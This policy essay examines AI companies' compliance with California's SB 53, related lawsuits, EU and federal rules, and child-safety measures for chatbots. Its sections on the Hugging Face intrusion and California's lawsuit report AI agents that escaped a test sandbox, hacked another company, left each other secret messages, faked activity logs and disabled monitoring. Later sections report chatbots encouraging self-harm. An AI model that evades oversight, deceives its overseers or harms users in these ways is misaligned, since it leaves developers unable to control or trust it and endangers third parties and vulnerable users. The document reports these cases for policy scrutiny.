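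Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a conflict of interest much like that of a COPPA certifier that sells advice to its members.

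Evaluators given inside access could eventually check the promises that nobody outside can. METR's staff, for instance, can find out whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its research, which no outsider could have done a year ago. But they can't make the company wait, and Anthropic grants the access voluntarily. OpenAI's first pilots are due to end within months, and what it offers the assessors next will be better evidence of its intentions than its pledge was.

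## How AI companies respond to binding safety duties

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each company still writes its framework and can revise it, but its interpretation is no longer final, because the state attorney general can take a disagreement about the wording to court.

### What SB 53 requires

Large developers have six main duties under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

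| Duty | Details | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Cover ten topics, review it yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | The public |
| Follow the framework | Do what the published text says | Nobody routinely |
| Report on each new model | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time of release | The public, with redactions |
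| Report critical safety incidents | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | State officials |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | State officials |
| Protect whistleblowers | Do not retaliate, and provide an anonymous internal channel | The company's officers and directors, and the attorney general if an employee goes to him |

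SB 53 requires companies to report on each new model by the time outsiders can use it, even if they call the release experimental. This addresses late safety reports like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or testing, but a company would find it hard to claim that exemption for a product with hundreds of thousands of users.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on an older state law that protects employees who report violations, which may not help her if the danger she has found breaks no law.

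The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Some of the duties, including incident reporting, also apply to smaller frontier developers, but only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year face the penalty. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue for that year. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so a breach that lasts a month might count as one violation or thirty.

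The public can't see much of what companies tell the state. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can get the incident reports through a public records request, and that the versions sent to legislators may leave out trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

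### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards for such a model and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

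Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company blamed the framework's "ambiguous" wording. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said a company needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

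A company might reasonably save these safeguards for more independent models, as OpenAI's reading does, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage by deceiving people. But an explanation published on the day of release is weak evidence of what the framework meant before then. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI wrote the framework and could have corrected it earlier.

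OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but would treat it as high because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it might well have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

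SB 53 would excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI about its compliance if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, although an honest misreading could presumably lead to a smaller penalty.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled which reading is right. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard.

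### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

A company is more likely to break a specific promise than a vague one. If its framework says that two outside teams will test every model before release, an attorney general can check whether they did. A promise to seek outside input where appropriate leaves almost nothing to enforce. After the Codex dispute, a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer wording.

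SB 53 does little to prevent this because, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

The weakening of AI companies' safety promises looks like one trend that started before SB 53 and continued after it, so the timing doesn't show that liability made the frameworks weaker. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their promises more conditional in early 2025, before the law passed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect, but gave other reasons, including competitors' behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google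 DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. It can therefore make an ambitious promise in the voluntary policy without necessarily making it enforceable under SB 53, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply. This separation has some benefit for the public, because the company might otherwise have deleted its more ambitious goals. It also makes a before-and-after comparison harder, because only the voluntary policy existed long before 2026.

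OpenAI's next safety framework may be a better test of whether liability encourages vagueness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI now knows that a watchdog will check each release against their exact wording. If the new version has fewer commitments that an outsider can check than the April 2025 version, that would support the idea. The evidence would be stronger if developers the law doesn't cover had not made similar cuts.

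The law makes such cuts easier to notice because a company must publish and justify any material change. But a company can still relax a requirement just before it applies, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. The company has 30 days to publish the change, so the public might learn about it only after the model has been released.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

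In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require serious harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face intrusion involved no known harm of this kind.

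The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and a hacking test is arguably not designed to make a model deceive OpenAI.

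There was also evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. The remaining question would be whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably argue that stealing test answers is far from killing 50 people, though a critic could reply that about 700 agents had attacked another company without being told to. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the fourth definition makes it less obvious than Snow's brief statement suggested.

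Under this threshold, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not by itself be reportable if nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include theft of weights that damages property. An employee might therefore be protected for disclosing a theft that damaged property, even though the company did not have to report it.

Because no report was due, the public depended on what the companies chose to reveal. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, but only for an 18-day period from 26 June. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore report a lot about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them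 earlier.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, which would fit the Hugging Face case. It would not obviously cover agents that take over parts of OpenAI's own network without reaching anyone else's.

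OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's request might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of the motive, but it isn't a good argument against the amendment, because a competitor whose agents can break into other companies should also monitor those agents.

### California's lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

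These older laws give Bonta remedies not listed in the penalty section of SB 53. He is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and for any profits it made from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, but the total could be large if the court counts a violation for every person misled.

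SB 53 doesn't block a case like this, because its duties add to those under other laws. A developer that meets every requirement of SB 53 therefore gets no general protection from lawsuits. By contrast, the COPPA safe-harbour programmes and Ofcom's codes both reward a company for keeping to an approved list of measures.

Xinhua also reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. If this is true, the gap may still have been legal under SB 53, since most or all of the incidents could have fallen below its reporting threshold. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.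 That sounds closer to the fourth kind of reportable incident, because these agents were in use rather than in a test. Any report to the state would be confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta did also disclose incidents that summer. But part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, and other labs having the same problem doesn't affect whether those statements were misleading.

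Bonta acted quickly by the standards of children's privacy cases. His office announced a formal investigation in September and a subpoena at the end of that month, in the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, whereas the ICO fined Reddit four and a half years after companies had to start following the Children's Code. However, a lawsuit isn't a penalty, and this one could easily take years. Bonta had also prepared for such cases, since he was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

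Other states are also using general consumer law. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. Earlier that month, a coalition of states had demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### The EU code and the other state laws

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

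These choices don't clearly show which companies are careful. xAI accepted the safety chapter, the most demanding part of the code for a frontier developer, and rejected the rest. By refusing to sign, Meta gives up an agreed way to demonstrate compliance with the Act and will probably have to answer more questions from the Commission. Signing doesn't give a company a formal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow official European technical standards.

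The code also sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents than California's SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. On its face, that rule fits an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face much better than SB 53 does.

The Commission said that during the code's first year it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented it as acting in good faith. It gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held that power for four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years from opening its first case, against X, to issuing a €120 million fine in December 2025. At that pace, the first decision about a frontier model would not come until 2028.

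New York and Illinois have joined California in imposing binding safety duties on AI companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Most of New York's law applies from 2027, so there is no record of compliance with it yet.

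### The federal turn of June 2026

The US has no general AI law, but in June 2026 the government showed it could stop a release anyway. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order from that month that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Under its terms, the order created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

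This is hard to call self-regulation. A company can still decide how to test its model and whether to join the framework, but it does so knowing that officials have already taken a competitor's products off the market. Lawfare describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice, which seems about right.

The framework also doesn't fit well among regulator-written rules, because its rules are not public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The ICO's standards are flexible, but a company can read them, disagree with the regulator's interpretation and appeal. Neither an AI company nor an outside researcher can measure compliance with an unpublished standard. Some secrecy about tests of dangerous abilities is justifiable, but the case for it is weaker when it covers who decides and on what criteria.

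Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that a frontier developer will give up a valuable product almost immediately if the order is specific and the penalty is serious enough. Violating export controls can be a crime, whereas the penalty for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation. The episode is much weaker evidence of how companies respond to a duty to manage risk, because the order left Anthropic very little to interpret.

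The government hasn't given up on voluntary promises either. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. At the same time, the FTC was reportedly likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### Lobbying for and against the rules

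California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have made large developers hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut down their models. OpenAI opposed it, and eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

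Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53. An earlier version of the new bill still required annual outside audits, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI would matter less if the law had kept the audits, because companies would have been required to use an outside auditor.

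Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. But the claim is plausible, because an incident could be reportable under the bill even if no one was hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the intrusion, since an annual audit could easily miss a fault in one test environment.

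Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI lobbied against it. The bill required fairly little change from Anthropic, which already had a framework. The legislature noted that the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry practice. Making that practice compulsory mostly restricted competitors that had done less, much as strict COPPA certifiers gain when the FTC removes a lenient one. Anthropic's support is good evidence that it will accept a law requiring what it already does, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a law requiring something new.

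Some of the industry has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Kumayama and colleagues note that SB 53 became law after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to oppose state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

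A single national law would spare developers from following different reporting rules in each state. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation. But Congress has not passed a general AI law, so removing the state laws now would leave the companies governed mostly by their own promises and the administration's decisions about individual models.

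xAI has used the courts instead. In December 2025 it sued to block a separate California law that makes companies disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. SB 53 is less exposed to that argument, because it lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

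## AI chatbots under child-protection rules

Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 deal mostly with disasters that haven't happened. Children's use of chatbots is a more ordinary problem, and it puts OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in much the same position as the social media platforms. All four companies run popular products that can harm some teenage users, and they could reduce the harm by changing the design. How they respond to child-protection rules is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI companies will behave as the platforms did.

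Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and some turn to them for companionship. A Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use them.

### Which British rules cover chatbots

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, so the Act covers a chatbot only if it works like one of them or can produce pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. The Act therefore covers a homework helper that searches the web but not a companion app, which plays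 a friend or partner, if the app meets all three conditions, even though the companion is probably the greater risk to a lonely 13-year-old.

*Growing up in the online world* (2026), the July consultation response from the UK science ministry, DSIT, states that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. But the gap has affected at least one well-known product, xAI's chatbot Grok. Early in 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made by Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). A provider could also, in theory, take a chatbot outside the Act by removing web search. That would make most chatbots much less useful, so the option is more tempting for companion apps.

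The government promised to close the gap in February, after the Grok scandal, as Insurance Journal's *UK Eyes Rapid Ban on Social Media for Under 16s* (2026) reported. Parliament then gave ministers the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power, and it plans to lay regulations in 2027. These would cover illegal content, such as messages encouraging suicide. A different rule would be needed for harmful but lawful content, such as bad dieting advice that a chatbot gives a child.

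In June DSIT announced further rules that would bar under-18s from chatbots whose main purpose is sexual relationships, and require users of general-purpose chatbots to prove they are adults before using sexually explicit features. In July it added mandatory breaks for all under-18s, without yet deciding how long or how frequent they should be. The ministry has promised these regulations within a year, so they cannot explain what companies did in 2025.

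The Children's Code has a much wider reach than the Online Safety Act. It applies whether or not users can contact each other, so it can cover a companion app that Ofcom can't regulate. 5Rights Foundation's *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the existing Code could protect children from AI if the ICO enforced it properly. This is plausible for data and default settings. But the ICO wrote the Code before ChatGPT existed, and none of its 15 standards deals directly with chatbots that express love for a child.

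The ICO has not revised the Code for AI, and Mondaq reports that revisions should come later. Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has also been legally required to write a separate code on AI and automated decisions, which must include guidance on children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The EU has a similar gap. Posos Devrani points out that its AI Act does not presume a system is high-risk because children are likely to use it.

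### California's law and the FTC inquiry

The best-known American law on companion chatbots is California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required operators to publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A person harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

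SB 243's duties to minors are default protections, but they apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, a weakness COPPA shares. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

Several other states have narrower laws. New York's, for example, requires platforms to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to detect when someone expresses thoughts of suicide, according to Privacy Security Academy's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety* (2025). In Congress, the proposed SAFE KIDS Act would require providers to assess the risks to children before launching a chatbot, before major updates and once a year, according to Senator Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026). The technology think tank ITIF objects to the general direction. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t)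 Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that legislators are recycling social media policies, such as age verification and bans, that cut children off from benefits without targeting the risks.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The companies had to answer, but the inquiry is a study and does not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the results in September 2024. At that pace, it would publish its chatbot findings in 2029.

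### Deaths, lawsuits and product changes

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling mattered to every chatbot company because free speech was one of their strongest defences. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided who was responsible.

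In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On the day they sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It later replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

The table lists the best-known changes that five companies made in response to concerns about minors (or, in xAI's case, about sexualised images) and what happened shortly before each change.

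| Date | Company | Change | Type | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly email to parents about a teenager's use | End-user tool | Lawsuit by two Texas families, December 2024 |
| August 2025 | Meta | Chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | Default | Leak of Meta's chatbot rules, two weeks earlier |
| September 2025 | Google | Extra safeguards in Gemini for under-18s | Default | "High risk" rating by Common Sense Media, a children's charity |
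| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | End-user tool | The Raines' lawsuit, August; FTC orders |
| October 2025 | Meta | Parental controls over AI characters, announced for 2026 | End-user tool | FTC orders, September |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Default | More family lawsuits, FTC orders, SB 243, a Senate bill |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Stricter rules for ChatGPT's answers to teenagers | Default | Deaths and pressure from lawmakers |
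| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Default | The Raines' lawsuit; SB 243 taking effect |
| January 2026 | xAI | Limits on sexualised images of real people, for users of all ages | Default | Grok scandal; Ofcom investigation |
| January 2026 | Meta | Teenagers' access to AI characters suspended | Default | New Mexico trial due in February |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Both | Florida's lawsuit, June |

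Seven of the 11 changes are defaults and three are tools. LSE also reports default protections on AI chatbots, which fits the idea that new entrants build their defaults first. But the list omits changes that drew little attention, and those are probably more often minor tools.

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Age prediction needs no action from the family. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as when the account is active. If it isn't confident that the user is an adult, it provides the under-18 version, which is close to how the Children's Code treats uncertain ages. An adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age.

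OpenAI's age prediction also fits poorly with the theory that companies prefer not to know which users are children. No American law required it, and it may give OpenAI the knowledge that triggers its duties to minors under SB 243. But OpenAI had another reason to want it, because Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, which is hard to offer safely without separating adults from children.

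Character.AI gave up the most. For under-18s, it replaced open-ended chat, its main product, with more limited features such as guided stories. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban was expensive but did not threaten the whole business. The platforms have made few comparable sacrifices, and none has removed its recommended feed for teenagers.

Google and xAI changed less for minors. Google loosened Gemini's age limit in 2025, opening it to under-13s whose parents allow it. xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion that July, when the risks of such products were already well known.

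### Tests of the safeguards

The June paper from DSIT cites two tests from 2025, both done before most of the changes. In the first, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. In the second, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots through children's accounts and recorded 669 harmful interactions. These groups campaign for tighter rules, and their testers steered conversations towards dangerous subjects, so an ordinary child would probably get harmful responses less often. The results still show that the chatbots often failed when a child raised such subjects.

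Tests run after the changes were smaller and had mostly poor results. In October 2025, a Washington Post columnist got around OpenAI's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In November, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude all missed warning signs of mental illness in longer conversations with test accounts set up as teenagers'. Common Sense Media tested Grok that winter and found that its Kids Mode did not reliably block sexual or violent material.

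Age prediction also makes mistakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, those minors would get the adult version of ChatGPT without having to lie about their age. That is still far better than self-declaration, but outsiders can't tell how well the system works now unless OpenAI publishes current error rates.

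None of these tests used the same method on the same chatbot before and after a change. Character.AI's ban is the easiest to check, since a tester can open an account as a 15-year-old and see whether open-ended chat is available. Even if the ban worked perfectly, this test would not show whether the teenagers who lost access stopped using companion chatbots or moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

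### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading the public about these risks, and want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

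Some of the demands have little to do with children. Xinhua reports that some states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the complaints also cover hacking by AI agents. A judge who finds that ChatGPT misled parents could order clearer warnings fairly easily, but would find it much harder to decide whether a future model is aligned with human values.

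OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". As in California's suit over the Hugging Face breach, other companies' conduct has little bearing on whether OpenAI misled anyone. The protections are more relevant, especially for harm after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. But a court has little reason, based on the tests so far, to assume that they work, and OpenAI may have to prove that they are industry-leading because it advertises them that way.

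The coalition is much smaller than the one that sued Meta in 2023, which included 42 attorneys general according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also reports that all the attorneys general in the new group except Arizona's are Republicans, and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits and was sued earlier by Florida in June and British Columbia in September. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the new suits extend the states' scrutiny from social media to AI after Meta's child-safety settlement. Hughes (2025), in *US regulators to use same playbook for battling social-media harms*, had already reported in December 2025 that regulators were applying their social media strategy to chatbots.

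### Did American lawsuits drive the changes?

In the second report, Wood finds it unclear why AI platforms recently made safety changes. According to Posos Devrani, Wood suggests that American court cases over children's suicides and enacted or proposed state laws may have contributed. In its announcement, LSE more confidently credits British and European rules, describing regulation as likely to be driving new measures on AI platforms and in gaming and video streaming. For chatbots, Wood's more cautious view fits the evidence better.

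American pressure came shortly before most of the changes in the table, while the British rules on chatbot breaks and sexual role-play were still only plans a year later. OpenAI also launched age prediction later in the EU than elsewhere, which suggests that EU law was not the main reason for it.

But the dates are weaker evidence than they look, because so much happened in the United States in the autumn of 2025. Between 14 August and 28 October there was the Meta leak, a letter from 44 attorneys general, the Raines' lawsuit, another letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the FTC's orders, a Senate hearing with bereaved parents, the signing of SB 243, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors. A safeguard announced on any day in that period would have come less than four weeks after one of these events.

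The clearest case of cause and effect is Meta's response to questions from Reuters. Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta confirmed that it removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. No court or regulator had ordered the change. Character.AI said it was ending open-ended chat after news reports and questions from regulators, but it was also defending several lawsuits and had good legal reasons not to mention them.

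State law alone explains little of what the companies did. SB 243 doesn't require parental controls, age prediction or a ban on open-ended chat, and OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks in August 2025, before the law passed. The bills that failed or were still pending may have mattered more, because some would have barred minors from companion chatbots entirely. A company gives legislators less reason to pass such a ban if it removes its riskiest feature first.

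OpenAI also needed the approval of the California and Delaware attorneys general for its corporate restructuring that autumn, which gave the two officials unusual influence over the company. In their September letter, they raised the deaths of young users. The effect of their influence is hard to separate from that of the Raines' lawsuit, filed a week and a half before the letter.

British and European regulators have changed chatbots too. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI added an age question for Italian users before the service returned. The same year, the ICO threatened Snap with an enforcement notice over its My AI chatbot, then dropped the case after Snap carried out a more thorough risk assessment. In January 2026 X announced tighter limits on Grok's images within days of Ofcom opening its investigation, though California and other governments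 were also pressing it. More recently, ten AI developers changed their data practices after ICO scrutiny (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*), but those changes did not concern the conversations that worry parents.

American pressure probably explains most of the timing of the 2025 changes, but the sequence can't show how much of that pressure came from lawsuits rather than news coverage or the threat of stricter laws, or what the companies would have done without it. The eight states' suits came too late to have caused any of the changes in the table, but they may help explain those changes, because the states can demand internal documents, as they did from Meta. Britain's mandatory breaks will offer another test. If OpenAI or Google introduces longer breaks for British teenagers and leaves American ones with a reminder every three hours, the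 British rule will be the obvious cause.

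## Whether the platform record predicts AI company behaviour

Unlike the rules on children and chatbots, frontier AI laws impose duties that no platform has faced, such as protecting model weights. Predicting how companies will respond to those duties takes an argument by analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. When governments imposed design duties, platforms changed their products.
2. The platforms changed most where a change was cheap, visible and easy to check. They changed least where it affected what drives use, or where they held the evidence.
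3. AI companies face similar incentives.
4. So AI companies will readily publish documents and announce changes, and will do less about costly duties that outsiders can't check.

The conclusion could be true even if AI companies are not much like platforms. Becker's deterrence model predicts the same behaviour from any company that considers only money, so seeing it in AI companies would be weak evidence that they resemble platforms. The platform record is more useful if it helps answer a question the model leaves open, such as whether compliance depends more on what it costs or on how easily it can be checked.

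### Where the platforms changed most

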